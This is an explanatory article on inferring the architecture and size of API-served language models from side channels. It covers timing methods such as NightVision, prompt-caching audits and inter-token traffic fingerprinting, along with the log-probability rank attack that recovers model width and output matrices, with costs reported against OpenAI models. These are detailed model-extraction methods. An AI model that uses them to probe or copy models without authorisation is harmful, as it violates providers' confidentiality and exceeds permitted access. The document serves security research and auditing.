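# What latency, power and watermarks reveal about an AI model's architecture and size

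## What is there to learn about a hidden model, and what is a side channel?

Most customers reach a large language model only through an API, an interface that accepts text and returns text. The model runs on its owner's servers, so the owner can keep its architecture secret. Most commercial providers do, according to Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*. A model's architecture is its structure, meaning the types, number and sizes of its layers, as distinct from its weights, the values it learned in training. The architecture affects how long the model's computations take and how much power they draw, so an outsider who can measure either one can try to infer the architecture.

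### Depth, width and parameter count

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of L layers, where L is the model's depth. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step transforms each token's vector separately. The vector length d is the same in every layer and is called the hidden dimension, or width. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Some APIs return the logarithm of the chosen token's probability, called its log-probability.

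The parameter count P is the total number of learned values, and in a plain design it follows almost entirely from L and d. For models that follow the pattern of Meta's Llama family, Ellis and colleagues use a formula that comes, without a negligible last term, to

P ≈ 2Vd + L(2 + 2r + 3f)d²

Here V is the size of the vocabulary, r describes how far the attention heads share their stored data, and f is the factor by which the feed-forward step widens the vector. The first term counts the parameters in the two matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into token scores. In the bracket, 2 + 2r comes from attention and 3f from the feed-forward step. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, a width of 4,096, a vocabulary of about 128,000, r = 1/4 and f = 3.5. The bracket is then 13, so the layers hold 6.98 billion parameters. The vocabulary matrices add 1.05 billion, which brings the total to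 about 8 billion, matching the model's name.

The number of parameters in the layers grows with the square of the width d, so an observer who overestimates the width by 20% overestimates that number by 44%, even with the depth exactly right. Models with different shapes can also have the same parameter count. A model with 8 layers of width 8,192 would have the same 6.98 billion parameters in its layers as Llama-3-8B has in its 32 layers.

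All this applies to dense models, in which every token uses every parameter. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, each layer has many parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to only a few of them. Such a model has two parameter counts, the total and the much smaller number active for any one token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two such models in detail. The larger has 128 experts in each layer, the smaller has 32, and both use four per token.

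| Model | Type | Depth L | Width d | Total parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | dense | 32 | 4,096 | 8.0 billion | 8.0 billion |
| gpt-oss-20b | MoE | 24 | 2,880 | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion |
| gpt-oss-120b | MoE | 36 | 2,880 | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion |

The larger gpt-oss model has 5.6 times the total parameters of the smaller one but only 1.4 times the active ones, so a measurement that tracks computation per token would place the two close together. Knowing the depth and width isn't enough to estimate the total either. With the true L and d of gpt-oss-120b and Llama's ratios, the dense formula gives about 5 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of the real total, because it leaves out the number of experts. Memory use does depend on the total, since the server must hold all the experts even though each token uses few of them, as *Tying the Loop*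 (2026) points out. The largest open models also have a wide gap between the two counts. DeepSeek (2026) reports that its V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones.

### Prefill and decode

A language model answers a request in two stages. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results for every layer in a cache. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. Each new token needs another pass through the layers, but the model reuses the cache instead of processing the earlier text again.

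Time to first token (TTFT) is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first output token. It includes network time and any wait in a queue, but if the prompt is long enough, most of it is prefill, when the model processes the prompt. In standard attention, the work per layer grows with the model's width and the square of the prompt length, and the model repeats that work in each of its L layers. TTFT therefore depends partly on the model's width and number of layers, and any customer can measure it with a simple timing program.

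### Side channels

A side channel is an unintended source of information about a computation, such as its duration, power use or emissions. The idea comes from cryptography. *Side Channel Cryptanalysis of Product Ciphers* (2000) calls the approach "cryptanalysis using implementation data". A cipher can be mathematically sound even if the program or chip that runs it leaks information.

*Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) gave the standard example. These cryptographic systems raise a number y, which an eavesdropper can see, to a secret power x. A simple program goes through the binary digits of x one at a time, multiplying by y if the digit is 1 and skipping the multiplication if it is 0. Because the attacker knows y, they can calculate how long the next multiplication would take, if it happened, for many values of y. If the total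 times are longer for the values that make that multiplication slow, the digit is probably 1. If the total times are unrelated to how long that multiplication would take, the digit is 0. The attacker then moves on to the next digit.

The timing differences are small. On a 120 MHz Pentium, Kocher measured an average of 1,168 microseconds per multiplication, with a standard deviation of 12. Even so, with batches of 250 timings, the right guess fit the measurements better than a wrong one in 88.5% of trials. An attacker can also detect mistakes, because after a wrong digit the later predictions stop matching the measured times.

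Power use can reveal a computation more directly. In *Differential Power Analysis* (1999), Kocher, Jaffe and Jun described how to put a small resistor in a smart card's power line and record the current over time while the card encrypts. This recording is called a trace. Their example cipher, DES, repeats the same scrambling step 16 times, and all 16 rounds are visible to the eye in a single trace. Counting these rounds is the closest analogy in classical cryptography to counting a neural network's layers.

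A cryptographer normally knows the algorithm and wants the key, whereas someone studying a hidden language model wants to learn the design of the algorithm itself. In early work, Kocher assumed that the attacker knows the target's design, but remarked that timing would probably reveal the design too. Kocher and colleagues also reported using power analysis to reverse-engineer unknown algorithms.

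Operators add watermarks to a model's output on purpose, so a watermark is not a side channel in this sense. An inference-time watermark is a statistical signal created by changing how the system chooses tokens, so that anyone with a secret key can later test whether a text came from that system. A single word is not enough to detect the signal, but over a long passage the token choices show a slight bias that can be predicted only with the key. A watermark is called undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish watermarked text from ordinary output without the key. The operator intends the watermark to reveal where the text came from, and whether it also reveals something about the model is a separate question.

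### Architecture, weights and other people's text

An attacker may want a model's architecture, its weights, or the text that another user typed. Talk of "stealing a model" or of a model that "leaks" tends to conflate these three targets, but success with one doesn't imply success with the others.

A model's architecture takes far less information to describe than its weights. The main facts about the architecture of gpt-oss-120b fit on a page, while its weights fill a 60.8 GiB file, and OpenAI used 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 processors to train them. In *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks*, Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues (2019) separate violations of model privacy, which hurt the owner, from violations of user privacy, which expose a person's voice commands or medical recordings. In one attack they review, the attackers read the architecture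 more or less directly from power traces, but needed a statistical analysis of many traces to recover the weights. They then recovered users' inputs in a further step.

Timing is a good illustration of why the targets come apart. Isakov and colleagues argue that it typically reveals how much work a task takes and nothing about the data in it. A plain feed-forward network performs the same operations whatever the input, so its running time carries information about its layers and almost none about the picture or sentence that went in. (Networks whose running time depends on the input are an exception, and the survey counts them as inherently vulnerable.)

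An experiment on electromagnetic emissions gives similar evidence about weights. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) ran 15 well-known image-recognition networks on a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer, and recorded the radiation from its graphics chip. They made eight copies of each architecture with different random weights, used five to train and validate a classifier, and kept three for testing. The classifier identified the right architecture for 99% of the test traces, although none of those weights had been used in training or validation. Because the signal barely changes with the weights, it is useful for identifying the architecture but close to useless for recovering the weights.

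### Recognising a known model and reconstructing an unknown one

The 99% result from Horváth and colleagues is for identification, which means picking the target from a list of known models. It does not measure reconstruction, which means recovering the architecture of a model that the observer has not seen before. Their attacker knows from the start that one of the 15 networks is running, and has already profiled all 15 by recording them on an identical device. The experiment used the same device for profiling and for the attack.

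If a classifier of this kind is right 95% of the time across 15 known models, it will still always be wrong about a sixteenth, because it can only answer with one of the 15. It may well give one of them a high probability, since the 15 probabilities must add up to one whether or not the true model is on the list. If half the machines an observer meets run unlisted models, overall accuracy drops to 47.5%, and the classifier gives no reliable warning of which answers are for unlisted models.

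The amount of information needed also differs greatly. Choosing one of 15 options takes less than four bits. If a model can instead have any depth up to 128 and any width up to 16,384 in steps of 128, there are 16,384 combinations, so choosing one takes 14 bits, not counting any details about experts.

Horváth and colleagues acknowledge that their attack fails on an architecture outside the profiled set. They expect that more profiling would cover many more designs. They also sketch a layer-by-layer method, which they used to mark the layer boundaries in a network of three layers with 32 neurons each. This is progress towards reconstruction, but that network is far smaller than one with 36 layers of width 2,880. Proprietary frontier models pose a more basic problem, because no outsider has a copy to profile.

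Identifying a hidden model is still very useful when the operator has simply deployed a published one. Anyone who knows the model's name can then look up its exact architecture, and can often download the weights for free.

Researchers report reconstruction as an error rather than a success rate, which makes the results look worse than they are. Ellis and colleagues estimated the hidden dimension of 32 open models with an average error of 23%, and got it exactly right for four. Given an accurate hidden dimension, their estimates of depth and parameter count for models with at least three billion parameters were off by about 53%. These errors can't be compared with a 99% success rate on a list of 15, because reconstruction is a harder task.

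### Who wants to know

Competitors are the most obvious group that would want to learn a hidden model's design. Isakov and colleagues list theft and resale among the motives for taking a model. They add that good hyperparameters (design and training settings, such as depth and width) can be hard to find because the search takes many experiments and much human effort. A rival who learns them can skip part of that search. But the rival still has to pay for the training run, so the architecture alone is worth far less than the weights.

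Some attackers want a surrogate, a similar model of their own on which to prepare attacks. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) explains that inputs that fool one model often fool a similar one, and that they are much easier to find when the attacker can see inside the model. Knowing the hidden model's architecture helps the attacker build a surrogate. The review also distinguishes copying a model's exact predictions, including its errors, from matching its performance on the task. An attacker who only wants to match performance can train a model on the API's answers and may never need to know how many layers the original has.

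Some people have non-adversarial reasons to investigate a hidden model. Ellis and colleagues mention auditors, security researchers and digital forensics experts who come across an unknown API and need to characterise it. An auditor who suspects that a vendor has quietly swapped in a smaller model may only need to identify which of two candidate models is running.

Finally, analysts want to know what a model costs to run. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) calls model size a primary reference point for interpreting capabilities and costs. When a developer doesn't disclose the size, analysts usually estimate it from the economics of serving. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) puts the uncertainty of that method at a factor of two or more, because analysts have to guess the hardware, the serving software and the number of requests processed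 together. An estimate that is wrong by half could still be an improvement for analysts, but it would be of very little use to an engineer who wanted to rebuild the model.

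## What can response times reveal about a model behind an API?

A network that computes its layers one after another takes longer the more layers it has. *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels* (Duddu, Samanta and colleagues, 2018) used this to infer the depth of image-recognition networks from their total running time. Even this small experiment ran into the main difficulty with timing, which is that a network can be slow for reasons other than depth.

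### Depth from total running time

Duddu and colleagues timed 100 networks of various depths and layer sizes on an Intel Xeon server processor. They then trained several regression models to predict a network's number of layers from its running time. The best, a random forest, had a mean squared error of 3.77, so its typical error was about two layers.

The researchers tested the random forest on three target networks with 9, 11 and 13 layers, and it predicted 8.8, 10.15 and 12.8. They rounded every prediction up to the next whole number, which gave the right depth all three times. Ordinary rounding would have given 10 for the 11-layer network. Three targets are too few to know whether rounding up would work on other networks.

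Layer width also affects running time, which makes depth harder to infer. Duddu and colleagues found that wider layers take longer on real processors, although an ideal parallel processor would run them as fast as narrow ones. In their sample timings, variants of VGG16, a standard 16-layer network, took between 0.50 and 0.86 seconds, and variants of the 19-layer VGG19 took between 0.55 and 1.11 seconds. A running time of 0.7 seconds could therefore come from a network of either depth.

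Knowing the depth still reduced the computation needed for the rest of the attack. Duddu and colleagues ran an automated search over networks of the inferred depth, training each candidate to imitate the target's answers. The substitutes came within five percentage points of the targets' accuracy, but they were not reconstructions, since the 9-layer target had 309,290 parameters and its substitute had 535,114.

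The attacker in this experiment had much better access than an API customer. They used the same type of processor as the target and ran the target locally, with a clock that counted only the processor time spent on the neural network. For a remote service, Duddu and colleagues proposed, but did not test, a simple formula: response time = a × (processing time) + network time + jitter, where a is a scaling factor and jitter is random variation in the network delay.

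### How NightVision estimates depth

Ellis and colleagues designed their method, NightVision, for language models behind an API. It first estimates the width d from the log-probabilities the API returns. It then uses response times to estimate the depth L, and combines the two to get the parameter count P.

For the timing stage, the observer sends long prompts and asks for only one token of output, so that nearly all of the response time is prefill. Prefill involves two main kinds of work. Attention costs about ℓ²d per layer for a prompt of ℓ tokens, since the model compares each token with the ones before it. The model also multiplies each token's vector by large weight matrices, which costs about ℓd² per layer. Doubling the prompt length doubles the matrix work but quadruples the attention work, so attention dominates once the prompt is long enough. Ellis and colleagues therefore model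 the response time T as

T ≈ βLℓ²d + α

The constant β is the time one unit of attention work takes on particular hardware and software, and α is a fixed overhead.

"Long enough" can mean very long. Ellis and colleagues give a formula for the prompt length at which attention starts to dominate, based on the model's width, the size of its feed-forward layers and the size of the data it stores for attention. For Llama-3.1-8B it comes to about 16,000 tokens, and their measurements on that model would run from half that length to twice that length. (The formula needs dimensions that an outsider doesn't know, so a real observer would have to use estimates or simply try a wide range of lengths.)

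At each of 24 prompt lengths, they send three warm-up requests and then 100 timed ones. They discard the most extreme times, average the rest, and subtract the time for a one-token prompt, which removes most of the delay unrelated to prompt length. They drop 12 of the 24 lengths, mainly the short ones where attention does not yet dominate.

To interpret a response time, the observer needs a value for β, which comes from calibration on open models. L and d are public for these models, so the observer can plot T against Lℓ²d for all of them together and fit a straight line, whose slope is β. For the hidden model, the observer can only plot T against ℓ², which gives a line with slope βLd. Dividing that slope by β and by the estimated width gives L.

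Ellis and colleagues found that a single value of β works reasonably well for Llama-style models with more than about three billion parameters. Older GPT-style models, which have two matrices in each feed-forward step instead of three, fit the line less well. β depends on the chip, the efficiency of the software, the numerical precision and how the work is divided between chips, so one value works for many models only if all of these stay roughly the same.

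The last step applies the parameter formula from the previous section, P ≈ 2Vd + L(2 + 2r + 3f)d². If the observer doesn't know r (the sharing of attention data) or f (the widening in the feed-forward step), NightVision uses the values for Llama-3-8B, which make the term in brackets equal to 13.

### A worked example

Suppose the reference model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so L·d is 131,072. The observer times a hidden model on the same hardware and finds that its response time rises 2.5 times as steeply with ℓ². Since β is the same for both, the hidden model's L·d must be 2.5 × 131,072 = 327,680. If its width is 5,120, it has 327,680 / 5,120 = 64 layers.

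The layers then hold 13 × 64 × 5,120² = 21.8 billion parameters. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the two vocabulary matrices add 1.3 billion, for a total of 23.1 billion.

Everything here depends on the width, which the observer got from somewhere else. The timing only determined the product L·d, and any combination of depth and width with the same product fits the measurements equally well:

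| Width d used by the observer | Depth L that follows | Parameter count P that follows |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 80 | 18.5 billion |
| 5,120 | 64 | 23.1 billion |
| 6,144 | 53.3 | 27.7 billion |
| 8,192 | 40 | 37.0 billion |

Suppose the true width d is 5,120 and the observer uses 6,144, which is 20% too high. The estimated depth L is then 17% too low and the estimated parameter count 20% too high. If the depth were known, the same mistake would make the estimate of the layers' parameters 44% too high. The error is smaller here because the low depth partly offsets the high width. The layers hold 13 × (L·d) × d parameters, and the timing fixes L·d, so the estimate grows in proportion to d rather than d².

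Unknown hardware speed distorts the result in a similar way. If the hidden model runs on chips twice as fast as the reference machine, its β is half as large, so the measured slope corresponds to an L·d of 655,360, or 128 layers at a width of 5,120. An observer who assumes equal speeds gets 64 layers and about half the true parameter count. Repeating the measurement won't reveal the mistake, because the times are accurate.

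Ellis and colleagues correct for differences between platforms with a single conversion factor. The observer computes it by timing a set of models on the target's platform and comparing the results with those from the reference platform. The researchers tested this on two Nvidia chips, the H200 and the A100, using one to calibrate and the other as the target. The average error was about 50%, much the same as when both sets of measurements came from an H200.

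That test was favourable, because the researchers could run their own models on both chips. The procedure requires only estimated widths for the models on the target platform, not their depths. This makes it more practical, but the conversion factor then includes any difference in typical depth between the two sets of models. If the provider's models are on average twice as deep as the reference models, the provider's hardware will look half as fast as it is, and the estimated depth will be half the true one. A provider that serves open models on the same hardware as its closed ones would be easier to calibrate against, because both sets could then include the same models.

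### How accurate the estimates were

Ellis and colleagues evaluated NightVision on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. They report two kinds of result. In one, they gave the timing stage the true width, which tests the timing alone. In the other, they used the width that NightVision had estimated, which is what an outsider would have.

| Width used in the timing stage | Average error in d | Average error in L | Average error in P | Models |
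|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | none | about 50% | about 50% | at least 3 billion parameters |
| Estimated | about 40% | about 25% | about 65% | 4 billion (dense) to 30 billion (MoE) |

The depth estimates were better with the wrong width than with the right one. This may be partly because the two averages cover different sets of models. Errors may also cancel. Suppose that timing gives an L·d that is half the true value, and that the estimated width is 40% too low. Dividing L·d by that width gives a depth that is only 17% too low, while the parameter count is 70% too low. This is close to the pattern in the second row. Ellis and colleagues don't say whether the average errors were too high or too low, so this explanation is only a guess, but the 25% figure probably shouldn't count as evidence that the timing works well.

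Timing worked well for some models. The errors in depth and parameter count were 16% and 14% for Qwen2.5-7B, 20% and 18% for OLMo-3-7B, and 35% and 30% for Qwen3-8B. Ellis and colleagues are inconsistent about which width they used for these figures, but it appears to have been the true one. About 85% of Qwen3-8B's parameters are in its layers, so with the correct width, a 35% error in depth should produce a 30% error in parameter count, which is what they report.

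The errors in P are also somewhat lower than an outside observer should expect, because Ellis and colleagues gave the formula details that such an observer may not have. They used the exact vocabulary size, which they say rarely changes the result by more than 2%. They also used each model's actual ratios r and f where they had them on record, and these can matter much more. In Qwen2.5-7B, the feed-forward step widens the vector by a factor of 5.3, so the bracket in the formula is about 18 instead of 13. An observer who used the Llama values would underestimate the parameters in its layers by 28%, even with the exact depth and width.

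The method is unreliable for models below three billion parameters, where its estimates of both depth and parameter count were often more than double the true values (errors over 100%). Ellis and colleagues think this is because prefill is no longer the largest part of the response time in small models, so the formula's assumptions don't hold. They describe the errors for larger models as often below 30%, although a few large errors raise the average to about 50%.

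One of those bad cases is IBM's Granite-3.0-8B, which accepts at most 4,096 tokens. According to the formula for the minimum prompt length, attention would only start to dominate at about 14,600 tokens. The model can't accept a prompt that long, so the error comes from its input limit, not its size.

NightVision underestimates the number of layers in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models. Some of their layers use a form of attention called DeltaNet, whose computation grows in proportion to ℓ rather than ℓ², so these layers add almost nothing to the slope that NightVision measures. If only a quarter of a model's layers used standard attention, an observer who assumed a Llama-style design would count roughly a quarter of its layers. Ellis and colleagues suggest identifying the model's family first and then using a separate calibration for it, which would need another open model of the same type.

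It isn't clear how general this problem is. OLMo 3 also mixes two kinds of layer, and in one kind a token can attend only to a limited window of recent text. The compute those layers need should also grow more slowly than ℓ², yet the depth estimate for OLMo-3-7B was one of the best. Ellis and colleagues don't explain the difference.

For MoE models, timing can at most help estimate the depth, because the parameter formula for dense models leaves out the number of experts. Even with the true depth and width of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the formula with Llama's ratios gives 3.2 billion parameters instead of 30.5 billion.

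Ellis and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They say the timing estimates assume that prefill takes up most of the measured time and that the serving system has been calibrated. They add that nobody has tested the estimates on MoE deployments or in varied serving environments, and that their models come from only a few families.

The researchers ran every model themselves, processing one request at a time with no other users. They did not test any closed commercial models, or open models on a commercial provider's servers. The largest model they tested had 30 billion parameters, about a fiftieth of the total for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A model as large as V4-Pro has to be spread over many chips, and if those chips share the work of each layer, prefill gets faster and the model looks shallower. The experiments show that response times contain information about depth under laboratory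 conditions, but it is still unknown how much of that information remains in a commercial service.

The timing stage, by contrast, needs only a tiny fraction of the tokens that NightVision uses to estimate the width. Ellis and colleagues fixed its budget at 10 million tokens because more queries barely improved its accuracy for larger models. An observer who already had a good value for d from another source could skip the width estimation.

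### What prompt caching revealed about an OpenAI model

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) used response times to find evidence that OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-3-small is a decoder-only transformer. An embedding model turns a text into a single vector that other programs can use for tasks such as search. OpenAI had not published anything about this model's architecture.

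Response times can reveal something about a model's architecture if the server uses prompt caching. The server keeps the intermediate results for one prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins with the same words, which makes the second response faster. This works in a decoder-only model because each token attends only to earlier tokens, so the results for the shared beginning are the same whatever comes afterwards. In an encoder, each token attends to the whole text, so a different ending changes the results for the beginning too, and the server has to compute everything again. If a shared beginning makes the second response faster even though the endings differ, the model can't be an encoder of this kind.

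To test for this, Gu and colleagues compared two groups of response times. For the first group, they sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters up to 25 times so that the server would store it, then timed a new prompt that shared the first 95% of those letters and ended differently. For the second group, they timed new random prompts. They collected 250 response times for each group, in random order, and compared the groups using a statistical test with a false positive rate below one in a hundred million. The difference was significant for the OpenAI embedding model and for the same model on Microsoft's Azure service.

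The conclusion assumes that the model is a transformer, which is likely, but Gu and colleagues could not check this. It also assumes that the faster responses came from reused intermediate results, and not from a server that returned a stored answer to any sufficiently similar prompt. They checked this second assumption and found that the returned vector changed when the end of the prompt changed.

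The audit avoids the calibration problem that limits NightVision. Gu and colleagues only needed to know which of two groups of responses was faster, and both groups came from the same service over the same period. They didn't need to know the hardware's speed, because it affected both groups equally. But this design can only answer a yes-or-no question and doesn't measure a model's size. When they tested Llama models of different sizes on one provider's API, they found no clear relationship between a model's size and how easily they could detect caching.

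Finding no sign of caching in response times reveals very little about a model. Gu and colleagues found no significant difference in the response times of DeepSeek's API, even though its responses indicated that it was using cached text. They also detected no caching in embedding models from Google, Cohere and Mistral. Those models might be encoders, the services might not cache prompts, or the speed-up might be too small to measure.

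The full audit covered 17 API providers in September and October 2024 and detected caching at eight of them. Seven shared the cache between all customers. This is mainly a privacy problem, since one customer could learn from a fast response that another had recently sent a similar prompt. OpenAI fixed this for its embedding model after Gu and colleagues reported it. A cache that is private to each customer reveals just as much about the architecture, because an observer can send both prompts themselves.

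### Identifying models by the gaps between tokens

Both of those methods measure the time to the first token. *LLMs Have Rhythm* (Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) instead measured the gaps between tokens as a model streams its answer. The aim was to identify known models, not to estimate their depth or size.

The gaps between output tokens depend on a model's architecture, its size and the hardware it runs on. To separate the model's effect from the hardware's, Alhazbi and colleagues ran six small open models on the same graphics chip and had them repeat the same text. The models still differed in average speed, in how much the gaps varied and in the pattern of occasional long pauses.

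In the more realistic test, Alhazbi and colleagues used ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, through the companies' websites. An observer on the network sees only encrypted packets, each containing one or more tokens, so the researchers recorded each packet's arrival time and size, computed 36 statistics from these, and trained a neural network to identify the model. The observer only needs to record the traffic, without choosing the prompts or decrypting anything.

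The results depended on how closely the test conditions matched the training conditions. *LLMs Have Rhythm* reports F1 scores of 85% for traffic recorded on a different day, 74% for traffic from a different network, and 71% for traffic through a VPN, which reroutes and re-encrypts the connection. An F1 score combines how often the classifier is right when it names a model with the share of that model's samples it identifies. Random guessing among ten models would score about 10%.

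The scores only partly support Alhazbi and colleagues' claim that these patterns are inherent in the models and persist across networks. The fall from 85% to 74% suggests that the classifier relied partly on features of the connection it was trained on. The classifier also used packet sizes, so if OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral bundle tokens into packets differently, it could recognise the company without picking up anything about the model. Recognising the company and then guessing among its models would be right about 30% of the time, so this could explain some of the result but not all of it.

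*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) also identified cloud models from encrypted traffic, and its timing data had the same ambiguity. When it compared the gaps between packets across prompt types, it could not separate the model's token generation time from the effects of the serving system and how that system forms packets.

Alhazbi and colleagues have in mind a customer who suspects that a company claims to have its own model but secretly passes requests on to a well-known provider. This customer only needs to recognise the service, so it does not matter whether the timing pattern comes from the model or from the servers. The source matters a lot to someone who wants to know the architecture, because a provider could change the pattern by moving the same model to new chips.

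### What blurs the signal on a commercial service

Duddu and colleagues proposed a simple formula for remote timing that helps distinguish disturbances that add a delay to the response, like network time and jitter, from those that multiply the processing time, like the factor a.

Added delays interfere relatively little with these measurements. NightVision uses the slope of response time against prompt length, so a delay that is the same for every prompt doesn't affect the result. Averaging 100 requests reduces random variation by a factor of ten. This includes random delays that an operator adds on purpose, if they don't depend on the length of the prompt. Gu and colleagues found that more than half of the APIs they tested included the server's processing time in the response, often in undocumented fields, so an observer can sometimes avoid network delays entirely.

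Anything that multiplies the processing time is a more serious problem, because it changes the slope exactly as a change in depth would. Servers use **batching**, which means processing several customers' requests together, because it makes more efficient use of the chips. A new request may have to wait its turn, which adds a delay, and it then shares the chip with other requests, which multiplies its processing time. If other customers' work takes up a third of the chip during the measurement, prefill takes 1.5 times as long and the estimated depth is 50% too high. An observer could repeat the measurements at different times of day and keep the fastest results, but they still wouldn't know how busy the server was during those measurements.

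**Caching** can be even more disruptive if the observer overlooks it. Ellis and colleagues built their prompts by repeating a fixed passage, which is fine on a private machine with caching turned off. A service with prompt caching would already have stored most of each prompt from earlier requests. If 95% of a prompt is cached, the server does only about a tenth of the attention work, and the model would seem to have about a tenth of its real depth. The observer can easily prevent this by starting each prompt with different random letters, as Gu and colleagues did, so that the server has nothing to reuse.

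**Speculative decoding** affects the gaps between tokens. A small, fast model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model accepts them, they arrive together, and if not, the stream slows down. The timing therefore depends on both models and on how predictable the text is. Gu and colleagues cite work that uses the resulting delays between packets to learn about the content of other people's responses. Speculative decoding also makes the gaps less useful for learning about the model, although this should hardly matter for NightVision, which stops after the first token.

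**Routing** can send two identical requests to different servers. Gu and colleagues needed 25 repetitions to detect caching in OpenAI's embedding model, while one was enough for most other services. They suggest that OpenAI was distributing requests at random among several servers, each with its own cache. Some of the slower responses also contained slightly different numbers, possibly because they came from a different type of chip. If half of an observer's requests go to chips that are twice as fast as the others, the average slope will match neither type. The times may then form two clusters that the observer could analyse separately, but the observer still wouldn't know which chips produced which cluster.

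Response times also vary for reasons inside the model and the serving system, and *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026) lists several. Some networks adjust how much computation they do as they run, for example by stopping early or choosing experts, so two prompts of the same length can take different amounts of time. Memory access can cause differences even when the number of operations is identical. The paper also mentions guardrails, which are additional checks that a service runs on its inputs or outputs. If a guardrail reads the entire prompt before the main model starts, its running time will grow with the length of the prompt, and NightVision would attribute some of that time to the main model's layers.

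Researchers could use public models to measure how much unknown hardware and other customers' traffic affect NightVision's estimates. In 2024, Gu and colleagues timed Llama models with eight billion parameters on nine commercial services. The depth and width of those models are public, so researchers could run NightVision on the same kind of service and compare its estimates with the known values.

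## What do the answers themselves reveal about a model's size?

Response times give only the product of a model's depth and width, so NightVision finds the width from the log-probabilities that some APIs return with their answers, using a property of the last layer that nearly all language models share. Other methods estimate the parameter count from the text alone.

### The softmax bottleneck

To score the tokens in its vocabulary, a transformer multiplies its final vector h, which has d numbers, by a matrix W with one row for each token. The scores are called logits:

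z = Wh

A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Llama-3-8B produces about 128,000 logits for each prompt, but only 4,096 numbers determine all of them, a restriction called the softmax bottleneck.

A tiny model shows how the restriction reveals the width. Suppose the width is 2, the vocabulary has four tokens, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts produce the vectors (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, −1), which give these logits:

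| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 3 | −1 | 7 |

In every row, the third number is twice the first minus the second. An observer can find this pattern without knowing W or h. Any further prompt would also give a column that is a combination of the first two. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are independent, meaning none is a combination of the others. Here the rank is 2, the same as the width.

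In general, the logits from n prompts form a matrix Q = WH, where the columns of H are the n vectors h. The rank of a product can't exceed the rank of either factor, and W has only d columns, so the rank of Q is at most d. It equals d if W and H both have rank d, which in practice only requires enough varied prompts. The observer needs logits for only slightly more than d tokens, not the whole vocabulary.

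APIs return log-probabilities rather than logits, but this makes little difference. Each log-probability is the logit minus a constant that is the same for the whole column. The observer can remove that constant by subtracting the column's average from each entry, which leaves a matrix of rank at most d.

Rounding causes more trouble, because it leaves no column an exact combination of the others. Observers therefore compute the matrix's singular values, which measure how far its columns spread in each independent direction. About d of them are large and the rest are close to zero, so the sharpest drop marks the width. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) tested this on six open models, and five of the results were within one of the true width. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which gave 757 instead of 768. The paper traced the difference to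 the model itself, whose outputs use only 757 dimensions.

### Finding the width of OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues then applied the method to commercial models. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), who discovered the method independently, did the same in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also had a setting called logit bias, which lets customers add a number to the logits of chosen tokens, for example to block unwanted words.

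An observer can add a large bias to four tokens, which pushes them into the top five alongside the token that was already the most likely. After correcting for the known bias, the differences between the five log-probabilities equal the differences between the tokens' logits. The observer then repeats this with the next four tokens, so a full list of 100,000 logits takes 25,000 requests per prompt, though finding the width takes far fewer.

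Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's permission to try this on five models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

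OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right, but asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo. The researchers also extracted W for ada and babbage, up to multiplication by an unknown d × d matrix. Outputs alone can't identify that matrix, because changes to W and h can cancel out and leave the logits the same. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers.

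Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of the width of a version of gpt-3.5-turbo, based on nearly 6,000 lists of log-probabilities that they collected in February 2024. The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650, but the team concluded that the true width was probably 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the rank. About 500 faulty outputs would explain the difference.

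This adjustment is plausible but not very secure. Neither the width of babbage-002 (1,536) nor that of the gpt-oss models (2,880) is a power of two. Many widths are multiples of 128, and one such multiple, 4,608, lies inside the range Finlayson and colleagues measured.

They also inferred that gpt-3.5-turbo had about seven billion active parameters, because most known transformers of width 4,096 are about that size. They noted that its total could be much higher if it was an MoE model. The two gpt-oss models, for example, share a width but have very different totals.

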